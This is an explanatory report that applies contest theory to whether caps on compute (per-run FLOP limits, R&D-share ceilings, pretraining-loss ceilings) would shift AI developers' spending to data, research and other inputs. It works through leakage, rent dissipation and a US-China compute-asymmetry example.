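# Limiting one input in a contest with several, and whether compute caps would redirect AI competition

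## What does it mean to limit one input in a contest?

Economists call a competition a *contest* when rivals spend money or effort to raise their chance of winning a prize and nobody recovers what they spent. Elections, lawsuits, patent races and job applications all roughly fit. Competitors can usually use several *inputs* at once. For example, a job seeker can buy a better suit or spend evenings networking, and an athlete can train harder or take drugs. A regulator or league that wants to restrain the competition can often limit only one input, because the others are hard to measure or forbid. Contest theory, a branch of game theory, makes predictions about what competitors then do with the rest of their money.

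The problem is now a practical one in AI policy. The companies that develop the most capable AI models compete on computing power (*compute*), data, research ideas and staff, and many proposals to slow them down start with compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. AI chips are physical objects that a regulator can count and withhold, and very few firms make them, whereas anyone can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models. Compute is therefore the easiest input to limit, though the others matter too.

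### The vocabulary of contests

A *contest success function* is the formula that turns everyone's spending into each competitor's chance of winning. The simplest version for two players is the lottery form, own effort divided by total effort:

p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the two players spend, and p₁ is the first player's chance of winning. A raffle works the same way, so someone who holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30% chance of winning.

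Many contests reward a lead more sharply than a raffle does, and some reward it less. *Discriminatory power* measures how strongly a lead in spending raises the chance of winning, and it enters the formula as an exponent, α:

p₁ = x₁^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α)

If one player spends 60 and the other 40, the bigger spender wins 60% of the time when α = 1, about 69% when α = 2, and about 55% when α = 0.5. A sprint has high discriminatory power because the slightly faster runner nearly always wins, while an employer's choice among fifty similar applications has much less.

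*Rent dissipation* is total spending by all competitors as a share of the value of the prize. Suppose two equally good architecture firms compete for a commission worth $100,000 in profit, and the lottery form decides the winner. Each firm keeps spending until its last dollar adds one dollar to its expected winnings. An extra dollar from the first firm adds v·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², where v is the prize and x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' spending. Setting this equal to 1, with both firms spending the same amount x, gives x = v/4. Each firm therefore spends $25,000, so rent dissipation is one half, though each firm has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent one dollar.

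*Multi-activity contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2010) extends this formula to competitors with several inputs. In the model, a player's strength is the product of its inputs, each raised to its own exponent, and the contest's discriminatory power is the sum of those exponents. Suppose the architects compete with drawings and scale models, and each input has an exponent of one half. Each firm then spends $12,500 on drawings and $12,500 on models, and rent dissipation is again one half.

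A *cap* is an upper limit on how much of one input each competitor may use. It *binds* if someone would otherwise have used more. A twenty-page limit on grant applications binds an applicant with thirty pages of material but not one with twelve. If the client caps spending on scale models at $2,000 per firm, the cap binds both architects. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, their equal spending on scale models cancels out of the formula, and each firm still spends $12,500 on drawings. Both firms save $10,500 and keep their even chance of winning. But each would gain by secretly building a bigger scale model while its rival obeyed the cap. Arbatskaya and Mialon's model implies that evenly matched players have this incentive whenever the cap binds, so the cap needs to be enforced even if it benefits everyone.

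*Leakage* is the share of the spending removed from the capped input that reappears on other inputs. In the architects' case it is zero, but that result depends on the multiplicative formula. Two inputs are *substitutes* if one easily replaces the other, as online advertising can replace television advertising in an election campaign. They are *complements* if each is worth little without the other, like a finished commercial and the airtime to show it. The multiplicative formula is exactly on the border between the two. If the client cared only about the total a firm spent on drawings and models together, the two would be perfect substitutes. Each architect would move the whole $10,500 into drawings, leakage would be 100%, and the cap would save no one any money.

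### What AI developers spend on

Sastry and colleagues list three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute) and add the people who use them. This list is too coarse for analyzing a cap, because compute goes to several different activities.

Training the largest models begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. A model's *training compute*, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), grows with the model's size and the amount of data it processes. Next comes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as useful assistants. Each attempt requires running the model, so reinforcement learning uses a lot of *inference*, the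 computing needed to run an existing model.

Inference is an input in its own right. *GATE*, Epoch AI's (2025) economic model of automation, treats training compute and inference compute as separate quantities that jointly determine how much work AI can take over. A developer has to choose between training a larger model and running more copies of the one it has. The developer can also use more compute on each answer to get a better one, which is called inference scaling.

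AI models are trained on data from the internet, from people paid to write or grade examples, and from other AI models. Algorithmic research looks for ways to get more capability from the same data and compute. Sastry and colleagues give the transformer as an example. It is the design behind current language models, and its inventors had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had used.

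Researchers supply the ideas, and experiments, many of them small training runs, show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, writes that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas are good, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running. He borrows a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. *R&D compute* here means the computing a developer uses to improve its models, as opposed to serving customers. On that formula, a company that lost half its R&D compute would need about 1.76 times as much research labour to keep its pace. The exponents are a modelling choice, so this figure is only approximate, but the formula shows the kind of trade-off a company under a cap would face.

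Substituting labour for compute is harder when the labour itself runs on chips. AI agents now do part of the research at the leading companies, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that more compute therefore means more AI researchers as well as more experiments in parallel. A company short of R&D compute could hire people, but it could add AI researchers only by taking chips from something else.

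So almost every input on the list involves compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates this with an invented but detailed breakdown of one company's chips, in which 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities and 19% to serving customers. The training run that produces a particular model is one item within that 64%. Human researchers and human-made data are the main inputs that do not consist of computing, and even they are of little use without it.

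AI development is only roughly a contest in the economists' sense. The company that comes second still has customers and can use its training chips to serve them, so it recovers some of its spending. The theory is a better guide to which way spending moves under a cap than to exact amounts.

### Three limits that are easy to confuse

"Capping AI" may mean limiting the FLOP used in a single training run, the share of a company's compute that goes to R&D, or a measured result such as how well a model predicts text.

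| Limit | A rule of this kind | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Run ceiling | No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | The number of runs, experiments below the ceiling, algorithmic research, data, researchers, inference; also reinforcement learning, if the rule counts only pretraining |
| R&D-share ceiling | No more than 20% of a company's compute for capabilities R&D | Hiring, human-made data, inference for customers, the size of any one run within the allowance, the company's total stock of chips |
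| Loss ceiling | No model that predicts text better than a stated level | Reinforcement learning, inference, experiments, researchers, and algorithmic research that the company saves for later |

A ceiling on the compute used in a single training run is the simplest limit to write down, but it may restrict very little. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including ones that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A ceiling at 10²⁶ would not have bound most of those runs. A lower ceiling would bind, but a run of fixed size produces a more capable model each year as methods improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure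 of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the AI evaluation group METR who thinks that gains in compute efficiency, rather than in the amount of compute, are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

An R&D-share ceiling covers much more. Larsen and Dean, who propose one, define capabilities compute as any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. The ceiling therefore applies to reinforcement learning and AI research agents as well as pretraining. Larsen and Dean concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. The ceiling also limits only a fraction of a company's compute, and the total can grow. A company that cut its R&D share from 64% to 20% while expanding its stock of chips to 3.2 times its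 former size would do as much computing for research as before.

A ceiling on the R&D share also differs from a minimum for safety research, although both move compute around inside a company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, adding safety compute delays new capabilities only if it comes out of capability research, not if it comes out of the customers' portion.

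A loss ceiling limits the output of pretraining rather than its inputs. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. It is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to each word or fragment that actually comes next in a text. *Perplexity* is the same quantity with the logarithm undone, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as someone calling a coin toss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a measure that OpenAI and its competitors could share.

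Such a ceiling is attractive because a company cannot get round it by swapping one pretraining input for another. Better algorithms or cleaner data only bring the company to the ceiling sooner and more cheaply. But the ceiling does not limit gains made after pretraining, because, as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. If that is right, a ceiling at GPT-4's level would barely have affected most of the progress OpenAI made in those years.

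The limit would bind now. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to the same OpenAI data and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on a small set of held-out data, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, which input a limit constrains evidently depends on where progress is coming from that year.

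How well a cap works depends on how much spending moves to uncapped inputs and how much capability that spending buys. Suppose a cap makes a company cut $100 million from its training runs, and the company moves $60 million of that into experiments and data, where a dollar buys on average half as much capability as it did in training. The company then recovers 30% of the capability it lost to the cap. The average probably depends on how tight the cap is. A company that had divided its budget sensibly was getting about the same capability from the last dollar it spent on each input, so the first dollars it moves lose very little of their value, and later ones lose more.

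## When does a cap on one input raise spending on the others?

In a raffle-like contest between two equally matched competitors, a cap on one input raises spending on another if the two are substitutes and lowers it if they are complements. How much spending shifts also depends on how tight the cap is. If the highest bidder always wins, all of it can shift to the other input.

### Inputs that multiply

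Take again the two equally good architecture firms that compete for a $100,000 commission with drawings and scale models. If one of them becomes 1% stronger, its chance of winning goes from 50% to about 50.25%, and a quarter of a percentage point of $100,000 is $250. In the model of Arbatskaya and Mialon, an input's exponent is the percentage by which a firm's strength grows when it uses 1% more of that input. With an exponent of one half, 1% more drawings make the firm 0.5% stronger, which is worth $125. It therefore pays to add drawings until another 1% would cost $125, which is why each firm spent $12,500 on them. In general, each of two equal players spends the following amount on input k, where αₖ is the input's exponent and v is the prize:

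spending on input k = αₖ · v/4

A cap on scale models, however tight, causes no leakage, because spending on models does not enter this calculation. Producing 1% more drawings makes the firm 0.5% stronger whether it has built fifty models or one. The cap therefore does not change what another dollar of drawings brings in, so it gives the firms no reason to put the money they save into drawings.

By the same formula, each player's total spending is a quarter of the prize times the sum of the exponents, so rent dissipation, the share of the prize that the two players spend between them, is half that sum. If every input has an exponent of one half, the players spend 25% of the prize in a contest with one input, 50% with two, and 100% with four. Arbatskaya and Mialon don't consider sums above 2, because there is then no equilibrium in which players choose definite amounts.

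How much to trust this result depends entirely on the multiplicative formula, for which Arbatskaya and Mialon give a formal argument. They list conditions that a contest success function might reasonably meet and prove that only the multiplicative form meets them all. The proof relies most on the condition that if both players scale up one input by the same factor, neither's chance of winning changes. They point out that it then makes no difference whether one measures effort in hours or minutes.

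The condition is stronger than it sounds. It rules out a client who simply adds up what each firm has spent, although such a client seems reasonable. Suppose one firm has spent 20 on drawings and 10 on models, and the other 10 on drawings and 20 on models, so each has an even chance. If both double their spending on models, the totals become 40 and 50, and the firm that specialises in models wins 56% of the time. *Additive Multi-Effort Contests* (Hausken, 2016) uses a weaker condition, under which chances stay the same if both players' overall strengths grow by the same factor, and this leaves open how the inputs combine.

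Arbatskaya and Mialon's "cap" is also extreme. They compare a contest with a given input to one in which both players may use only a vanishingly small amount of it. They cannot set the amount to zero, because strength is the product of the inputs and both players would then have none. For equal players, the tightness of the cap matters little, since the capped input cancels out at any level.

The order in which players choose their inputs matters more. In the model, they choose all of them at once. *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2012) analyses a later version in which players see each other's long-run efforts before choosing their short-run ones. Total spending in that version is always lower than when players choose everything together. The quarter-of-the-prize rule therefore probably overstates spending where one input is a slow, visible investment such as a data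 centre.

### From complements to substitutes

The multiplicative model fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. The calculation below allows other values by keeping the raffle and changing how the inputs combine. It is original to this report, though each of its parts is standard in economics.

The shortcut with the quarter of a percentage point still works. A firm spends a quarter of the prize on an uncapped input, times the percentage by which 1% more of that input raises its strength. In the multiplicative model that percentage is a fixed exponent. In general it varies with how much of each input the firm is using, and if doubling all inputs doubles strength, the percentages for the various inputs always add up to 1. One can then read each of them as the input's *share* in producing strength:

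spending on an uncapped input = (v/4) × that input's share in producing strength

A cap on models therefore affects spending on drawings only by changing the drawings' share. If that share rises when models become scarce, the cap raises spending on drawings.

The usual formula for varying the elasticity, written σ, is the constant-elasticity production function. Let x be a firm's spending on models, which the client caps, and y its spending on drawings. With equal weights, strength is

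s = (½·x^ρ + ½·y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

An elasticity of 2 means that if models become 1% dearer relative to drawings, a firm shifts its mix by 2% towards drawings. As σ approaches 1 the formula turns into the multiplicative one with exponents of one half. Doubling both inputs doubles strength at every value of σ, so the elasticity is the only thing that changes. The share of drawings is y^ρ / (x^ρ + y^ρ), which gives

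y = (v/4) · y^ρ / (x^ρ + y^ρ)

When the inputs are substitutes (σ above 1), ρ is positive, a smaller x raises the share of drawings, and leakage is positive. When they are complements (σ below 1), ρ is negative, a smaller x lowers that share, and leakage is negative.

Amounts here are in thousands of dollars, so the prize is 100. Without a cap, each firm spends 12.5 on models and 12.5 on drawings at any elasticity, and its strength is 12.5. If the client caps models at 5, each firm spends 7.5 less on them. At an elasticity of 2, the equation becomes y + √(5y) = 25, so y is about 16.0. Spending on drawings therefore rises by 3.5, which is 47% of the 7.5 removed from models, so leakage is 47%. The table gives the other cases per firm, including an elasticity of 2.58, one published estimate for AI research.

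| Elasticity | Spending on drawings | Leakage | Total spending | Strength | Winnings from the first dollar over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 12.5 | – | 25.0 | 12.5 | – |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | −47% | 14.0 | 6.4 | $3.21 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 0% | 17.5 | 7.9 | $2.50 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 47% | 21.0 | 9.7 | $1.79 |
| 2.58 | 17.0 | 60% | 22.0 | 10.3 | $1.61 |
| Perfect substitutes | 20.0 | 100% | 25.0 | 12.5 | $1.00 |

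At an elasticity of 0.5, leakage is negative. Drawings are worth less without enough models to go with them, so the firms cut both, and the client's cap saves each of them 11 rather than 7.5. (The matching figures of −47% and 47% are no accident. With equally weighted inputs, an elasticity and its reciprocal always give equal and opposite leakage.)

Strength falls by more than spending in every row between the extremes. At an elasticity of 2, each firm spends 16% less and ends up 22% weaker, because it has too many drawings for its few models. A sports league that wants to save its clubs money will judge a cap by total spending, while a government that wants AI capabilities to grow more slowly will judge it by strength. Measured by strength, a cap with 47% leakage still has a considerable effect.

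The last column shows how much a firm would add to its expected winnings by secretly spending one dollar more on models than the cap allows while its rival complied. When the inputs are complements, that dollar adds more than three dollars. When they are near-perfect substitutes, it adds little more than it costs, since the firm could buy almost the same advantage legally. So firms have the most reason to break the caps that shift the least spending to other inputs, and a regulator who caps one of two complements should expect to spend more on inspection.

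Total spending never exceeds the uncapped 25 in the table. Each firm's spending on drawings is exactly a quarter of the prize times the drawings' share. The firm would spend more on models if the cap allowed it, so its spending on them is at most a quarter of the prize times the models' share. The two shares add up to 1, so the total is at most a quarter of the prize. The argument works for any number of inputs and any weights, as long as the competitors are equal and doubling every input doubles strength. Under those conditions, leakage cannot exceed 100%, though it can reach it. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, has a related result for contests with a single input: if a lottery decides the winner, a cap on spending does not raise the total.

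Having more competitors changes the amounts spent but not the pattern. With five equal firms, each would spend 16% of the prize instead of 25%, and a cap that cut models by the same proportion would have the same leakage. Making the contest more decisive raises all the amounts by the same proportion, until the equilibrium breaks down.

Tightening the cap does change leakage. For a cap that only just binds, leakage is (σ − 1)/(σ + 1), or one third at an elasticity of 2. As the cap becomes tighter, more and more of the removed spending comes back:

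| Cap on models (elasticity 2) | Leakage | Total spending | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 23.4 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 47% | 21.0 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 69% | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 100% | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Total spending is lowest with a cap of about 3 and rises again as the cap tightens further. Under an outright ban on models, each firm still spends the full 25, all of it on drawings, and ends up with half its former strength. A moderate cap on a substitutable input is therefore better than a ban for saving money. Tightening the cap further does reduce strength more, but it also raises the amount competitors spend per unit of strength.

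### Inputs that add up

Under the multiplicative formula, a firm that uses none of one input has no chance against a rival that uses some of everything. Hausken (2020), in *Additive multi-effort contests*, objects that this becomes less and less realistic as the number of inputs grows. A presidential campaign can win without volunteers who knock on doors, or without attack advertisements. In Hausken's model each input therefore makes its own contribution to strength, and the contributions add up:

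s = d₁·x₁^m₁ + d₂·x₂^m₂ + …

Here x₁ and x₂ are a player's spending on the first and second inputs, each of which costs one dollar a unit. The d's measure how effective the inputs are, and the exponents m measure how quickly returns diminish. Returns don't diminish when the exponent is 1, but at 0.5 a player must spend four times as much on an input to double its contribution.

Hausken proves that when one input has an exponent of 1 and the others have exponents below 1, additional inputs lower rent dissipation and leave the players better off. Arbatskaya and Mialon found the opposite for equal players. In Hausken's illustration, the prize is 10, both inputs have the same unit cost and effectiveness, and their exponents are 1 and 0.5. Each player spends 2.0 on the first input and 0.25 on the second, for a total of 2.25. Without the second input, each would spend 2.5 on the first. Total spending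 falls because the first quarter-unit of the second input adds as much strength as half a unit of the first, so each player uses it to replace some of the first.

If a regulator bans the second input, each player spends 0.25 less on it and 0.5 more on the first, a leakage of 200%. Total spending per player rises from 2.25 to 2.5, and strength does not change. The 100% ceiling on leakage does not apply here because doubling both inputs less than doubles strength.

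If the first input is banned instead, each player raises its spending on the second from 0.25 to 1.25. Leakage is therefore 50%, total spending falls by almost half, and both players are better off. Hausken notes that in this situation the players would jointly prefer to use only the second input, but neither will give up the first on its own. This supports imposing a rule from outside, provided it restricts the right input.

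The shortcut from earlier shows why the two models give different results. When no cap applies, each of two equal players spends a quarter of the prize times the percentage by which its strength rises if it uses 1% more of *every* input. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's model, this percentage is the sum of the exponents, so every additional input makes strength respond more sharply to spending, and the players spend more. In Hausken's model, it is an average of the exponents, weighted by how much each input contributes to strength. The first input supplies 2.0 of the 2.5 units of strength and the second supplies 0.5, so the average is 0.9. A quarter of the prize is also 2.5, so each player spends 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. An additional input with quickly diminishing returns pulls the average down. Removing it returns the average to 1 and raises each player's spending to 2.5.

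So the disagreement is about whether a new input gives rivals one more thing on which they have to match each other, or a cheaper way to do what they were already doing. Epstein and Hefeker studied a lobbying contest in which a second instrument can reinforce the first, and they also found that adding it lowers relative rent dissipation. AI development probably has both kinds of input, since every company needs some compute but could manage without a particular source of data.

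In Hausken's model, if no input has diminishing returns, each player puts everything into whichever input is most cost-effective. A ban on that input then moves all the spending to the next best one.

### When the highest bidder wins

Some contests work like an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder is certain to win and everyone pays their bid, including the losers. This is the limiting case of a contest as its discriminatory power becomes infinite. Most published work on capping one of two instruments uses this model, usually with lobbying as the example.

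In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, the economists Kaplan and Wettstein consider competitors who can bid with both money and effort when a regulator caps only the money. One of their examples is the University of Oregon, which followed strict rules on recruiting college athletes and spent $3 million on its football locker room. A competitor that reaches the cap can still raise its bid, but at a higher cost. They prove that the cap lowers the average bid but leaves average total spending unchanged. Leakage is therefore complete, since average spending on effort rises by as much as average spending on money falls.

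Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, their reply to Kaplan and Wettstein, explain why the cap doesn't change who wins or how much it is worth spending to win. They treat each competitor as choosing how much to spend rather than how high to bid. The cap changes the rate at which spending turns into bids by the same amount for everyone, so whoever spends more still makes the higher bid.

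Suppose two lobbyists compete for a prize of 100. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, with all amounts equally likely, for an average of 50. (A predictable bid would lose to one slightly higher.) Now suppose a regulator caps direct contributions at 20, and a dollar spent by other routes is only half as effective. Each lobbyist still spends 50 on average, with 18 in direct contributions and 32 by other routes. The average effective bid falls from 50 to 34 because the 32 counts for only half as much.

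In a raffle with the same prize and the same two instruments, each lobbyist would spend 25 directly if there were no cap. A cap of 20 causes no leakage. When both lobbyists are at that cap, another dollar of direct contributions would add $1.25 to expected winnings, but a dollar spent through the other route, which is half as effective, would add only about 63 cents, so neither lobbyist uses it. They use the other route only if the cap is below 12.5. With a cap of 5, each spends 15 there, and leakage is 75%. The two instruments are perfect substitutes throughout, since two dollars of one always have the same effect as one dollar of the other. Predicting leakage therefore requires knowing not only the elasticity of substitution but also how effective the next best input is and how decisive a small lead would be. AI companies that come second keep many of their customers, so the raffle seems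 the better guide for them, though a race to some decisive capability would be closer to the auction.

*Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform* (Pastine and Pastine, 2013) adds a politician who already prefers one side. Two lobbyists can give "hard money" directly to the politician, up to a cap, or unlimited "soft money" to friendly outside groups. The politician doesn't control soft money, so values it less per dollar. The lobbyist whose policy the politician dislikes has to outbid the other by enough to overcome that dislike. The paper measures the influence of money by this lobbyist's chance of winning, because the politician would never choose that policy without contributions.

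In one example, two lobbyists each value the decision at almost exactly 100, the politician's preference is worth 20, and a soft dollar is worth two thirds of a hard dollar. The paper's formulas imply that with no cap on hard money, the policy the politician dislikes wins 48% of the time. A cap of 70 lowers this to 39.5%, the lowest any cap can achieve. A complete ban lowers it only to 45.5%, losing most of the improvement.

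The disfavoured lobbyist needs the larger contributions, so a cap between 70 and 100 handicaps only that side by pushing it into soft money, the inferior instrument. Below 70, both sides use soft money. Tightening the cap then raises costs for both, but proportionally more for the favoured side, which had relied on soft money less, so the handicap shrinks. Pastine and Pastine prove that any binding cap reduces influence compared with no cap, and that some positive cap does better than a ban whenever the two sides would still compete through soft money under a ban.

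Pastine and Pastine also find cases in which a tighter cap lowers influence while total contributions rise, so the total can be a misleading measure of whether a cap is working. These results all assume that the politician reliably rewards money lobbyists have already spent. Pastine and Pastine acknowledge that this makes sense only if the politician hopes for more contributions later.

The finding that a cap leaves total spending unchanged in an all-pay auction also depends on the cap affecting both sides alike. Che and Gale show that total spending rises if the stronger competitor relies more on money and the cap on money binds only that competitor.

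## What changes when one competitor is stronger in the capped input?

A cap takes more from a competitor that is strong in the capped input than from one that is weak in it. This often makes the contest closer, and competitors spend more on their other inputs when a contest is close. A cap can therefore cause leakage even when the inputs multiply, where equal competitors showed none. The stronger side also has a reason to refuse the cap.

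### Why close contests cost more

When two architecture firms are equal, becoming 1% stronger raises a firm's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. If one firm is a 75% favourite, the same improvement adds only about 0.19 points for either firm, since one was already likely to win and the other to lose. In general it adds p₁ · p₂ percentage points, the product of the two sides' chances. In the model of Arbatskaya and Mialon, each side therefore spends

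spending on input k = αₖ · v · p₁ · p₂

where αₖ is the input's exponent and v the prize. With even chances, p₁ · p₂ is one quarter, which gives the earlier rule for equal players. The product shrinks as one side pulls ahead.

The formula also implies that the two sides spend the same amount of money, however unequal they are. The stronger side is ahead because its money goes further. If the first player gets rₖ units of input k for the price at which the second gets one, its odds of winning are

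p₁/p₂ = r₁^α₁ · r₂^α₂ · …

A very tight common cap leaves both sides with the same small amount of one input, so that input no longer affects the odds. Arbatskaya and Mialon define a restriction as *balancing* the contest if the favourite's odds are lower after it than before, even if the favourite has changed. They prove that restricting an input raises spending on the others exactly when it balances the contest.

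### A nine-to-one advantage in compute

The example below is this report's own calculation from these formulas. Two sides compete for a prize of 100 using compute and research, each with an exponent of 0.5. Research costs them the same, but one side gets nine times as much compute for its money. The ratio comes from Parrack, who estimated for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026 that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

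The leader's odds are the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, so it wins 75% of the time. Each side spends 0.5 × 100 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 9.4 on compute and the same on research, so the two sides together spend 37.5. A very tight common cap on compute makes the chances even, raises research spending from 9.4 to 12.5 a side, and cuts total spending to 25. Of the 18.8 that the two sides save on compute, 6.3 goes into research, so leakage is one third.

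The leader's payoff, meaning its expected winnings minus its spending, falls from 56.3 to 37.5. The follower's rises from 6.3 to 37.5.

The size of the US lead depends on what one counts. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) puts the national ratio at about 7 to 1. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and finds that the five largest American cloud companies owned 71%, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Parrack puts the ratio between one leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. The table shows the uncapped contest at each ratio, and its last row shows the result of a very tight cap, whatever the initial ratio.

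| Leader's compute advantage | Leader's chance | Research spending per side | Total spending | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 65% | 11.3 | 45.4 | 42.5 | 12.1 |
| 7 to 1 | 73% | 10.0 | 39.8 | 52.7 | 7.5 |
| 9 to 1 | 75% | 9.4 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| 14 to 1 | 79% | 8.3 | 33.3 | 62.3 | 4.4 |
| 34 to 1 | 85% | 6.2 | 25.0 | 72.9 | 2.1 |
| Any, with a very tight cap | 50% | 12.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

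The exponent of one half is an assumption with some weak support. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times faster, because research parallelises imperfectly, and the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. The support is weak because faster research is not the same as better odds of winning.

The result reverses if the follower is good enough at research. If the leader's compute money goes nine times as far as the follower's, and the follower's research money goes nine times as far as the leader's, the two advantages cancel. The uncapped contest is then even, and each side spends 12.5 on each input. A tight cap on compute removes the leader's advantage but not the follower's, so the follower becomes a 75% favourite and both sides cut their research spending to 9.4. With the same compute gap, the cap raises research spending only if the follower's research advantage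 is below three to one. Predicting leakage between the US and China therefore requires estimating who is better at research as well as counting chips.

### When total spending rises

Adding up the formula for both players and all inputs gives

total spending = 2 · α · v · p₁ · p₂

where α is now the sum of the exponents, or the contest's discriminatory power. A tight cap removes the capped input's exponent from this sum, which lowers spending. But if the cap also balances the contest, p₁ · p₂ rises, which pushes spending up. Arbatskaya and Mialon prove that total spending falls unless one side is far stronger than the other in the restricted input.

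In the example, the cap halves α, so total spending rises only if p₁ · p₂ more than doubles. That product cannot exceed one quarter, so it must have started below one eighth. The leader's chance of winning was therefore above 85% before the cap, which requires a compute advantage of more than about 34 to 1. Total spending was low in such a lopsided contest because the follower had nearly given up, and the cap gives it a reason to compete again.

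The threshold shifts if the sides also differ in research. Arbatskaya and Mialon give a narrower range in which total spending falls regardless of the other inputs. With these exponents, that range covers any compute advantage up to four to one.

### When both sides would agree

A player's payoff in the model is

payoff of player i = v · pᵢ · (1 − α · pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the rival's chance. In the uncapped example α is 1, so the payoff simplifies to the prize times the square of the player's own chance. The leader gains from a very tight cap only if this is less than 37.5, which means that its chance was below 61% and its compute advantage below about 2.5 to 1. The follower gains at any ratio. This is an instance of Arbatskaya and Mialon's general result that both sides benefit from a restriction only if they are similar enough in the restricted input.

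Every published ratio between the US and China is at least 2.5. At nine to one, the follower's gain of 31.3 exceeds the leader's loss of 18.8, so in principle the follower could compensate the leader for agreeing, for example with trade concessions. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, used theory and an experiment to study a similar bargain, in which unequal rivals could agree on how to allocate a prize before fighting over it. Broadly, they found that parity makes a peaceful settlement more likely.

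The result does not depend on the inputs multiplying. In one of Hausken's examples they add, and the players differ only in what the first input costs them. If those costs differ by a factor of less than about 1.5, both players would do better without the first input, yet both use it in equilibrium. If the factor exceeds roughly 2.3, the weaker player chooses to use only the second input, so a cap on the first would restrict only the stronger player.

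### A cap that binds only the leader

The results so far are for very tight caps. A real limit would more likely start somewhere between what the two sides use. In the nine-to-one example, let a unit of compute cost the follower 1 and the leader one ninth. Without a cap, the leader buys 84.4 units and the follower 9.4. Solving the model again for looser caps gives the following:

| Common cap on compute | Leader's chance | Research spending per side | Total spending | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
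|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 9.4 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| 44.4 units | 67% | 11.1 | 38.3 | 50.6 | 11.1 |
| 12.5 units | 50% | 12.5 | 38.9 | 36.1 | 25.0 |
| 5 units | 50% | 12.5 | 30.6 | 36.9 | 32.5 |
| Almost zero | 50% | 12.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The cap of 44.4 units slightly raises total spending. The leader saves 4.4 on compute, but the cap makes the contest closer, so both sides do more research and the follower, still below the cap, also buys more compute. Leakage is about 129%, above the 100% ceiling that applied to equal competitors. Total spending drops below its original level only when the cap is under about 11 units, which is close to what the follower used before the cap.

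The effect on capability is more worrying for a government that wants AI to advance more slowly everywhere. Under the 44.4-unit cap, the leader's strength is 21% lower but the follower's is 19% higher. At 12.5 units, the follower is a third stronger than it was without a cap. It is weaker than it was without a cap only if the cap is below about 7 units, which is three quarters of the compute it originally used.

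A limit that cuts both sides' compute by the same *proportion* leaves their chances unchanged in this model. If each side in the example must halve its compute, the leader remains a 75% favourite and research spending stays at 9.4 a side. Each side saves 4.7 and is better off. Both would also be better off if the leader's advantage were nine to one. Larsen and Dean's proposed ceiling on the share of a company's compute that goes to R&D is closer to this kind of limit than a fixed FLOP ceiling is, provided the two sides start from similar shares. A leader should therefore be more willing to accept a ceiling on shares than a common absolute limit, though the follower would prefer the absolute limit.

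### Who would break the cap

Agreeing to a cap does not remove the temptation to exceed it. Arbatskaya and Mialon show that a player gains by going over the cap, while its rival complies, if

c < (α · v / x̄) · p₁ · p₂

Here c is the player's cost per unit of the capped input, x̄ is the cap, α is the capped input's exponent, and p₁ and p₂ are the players' chances of winning under the cap. Multiplying both sides by x̄ shows that a player wants to cheat if its permitted amount of the input costs less than α · v · p₁ · p₂, which is 12.5 in the example.

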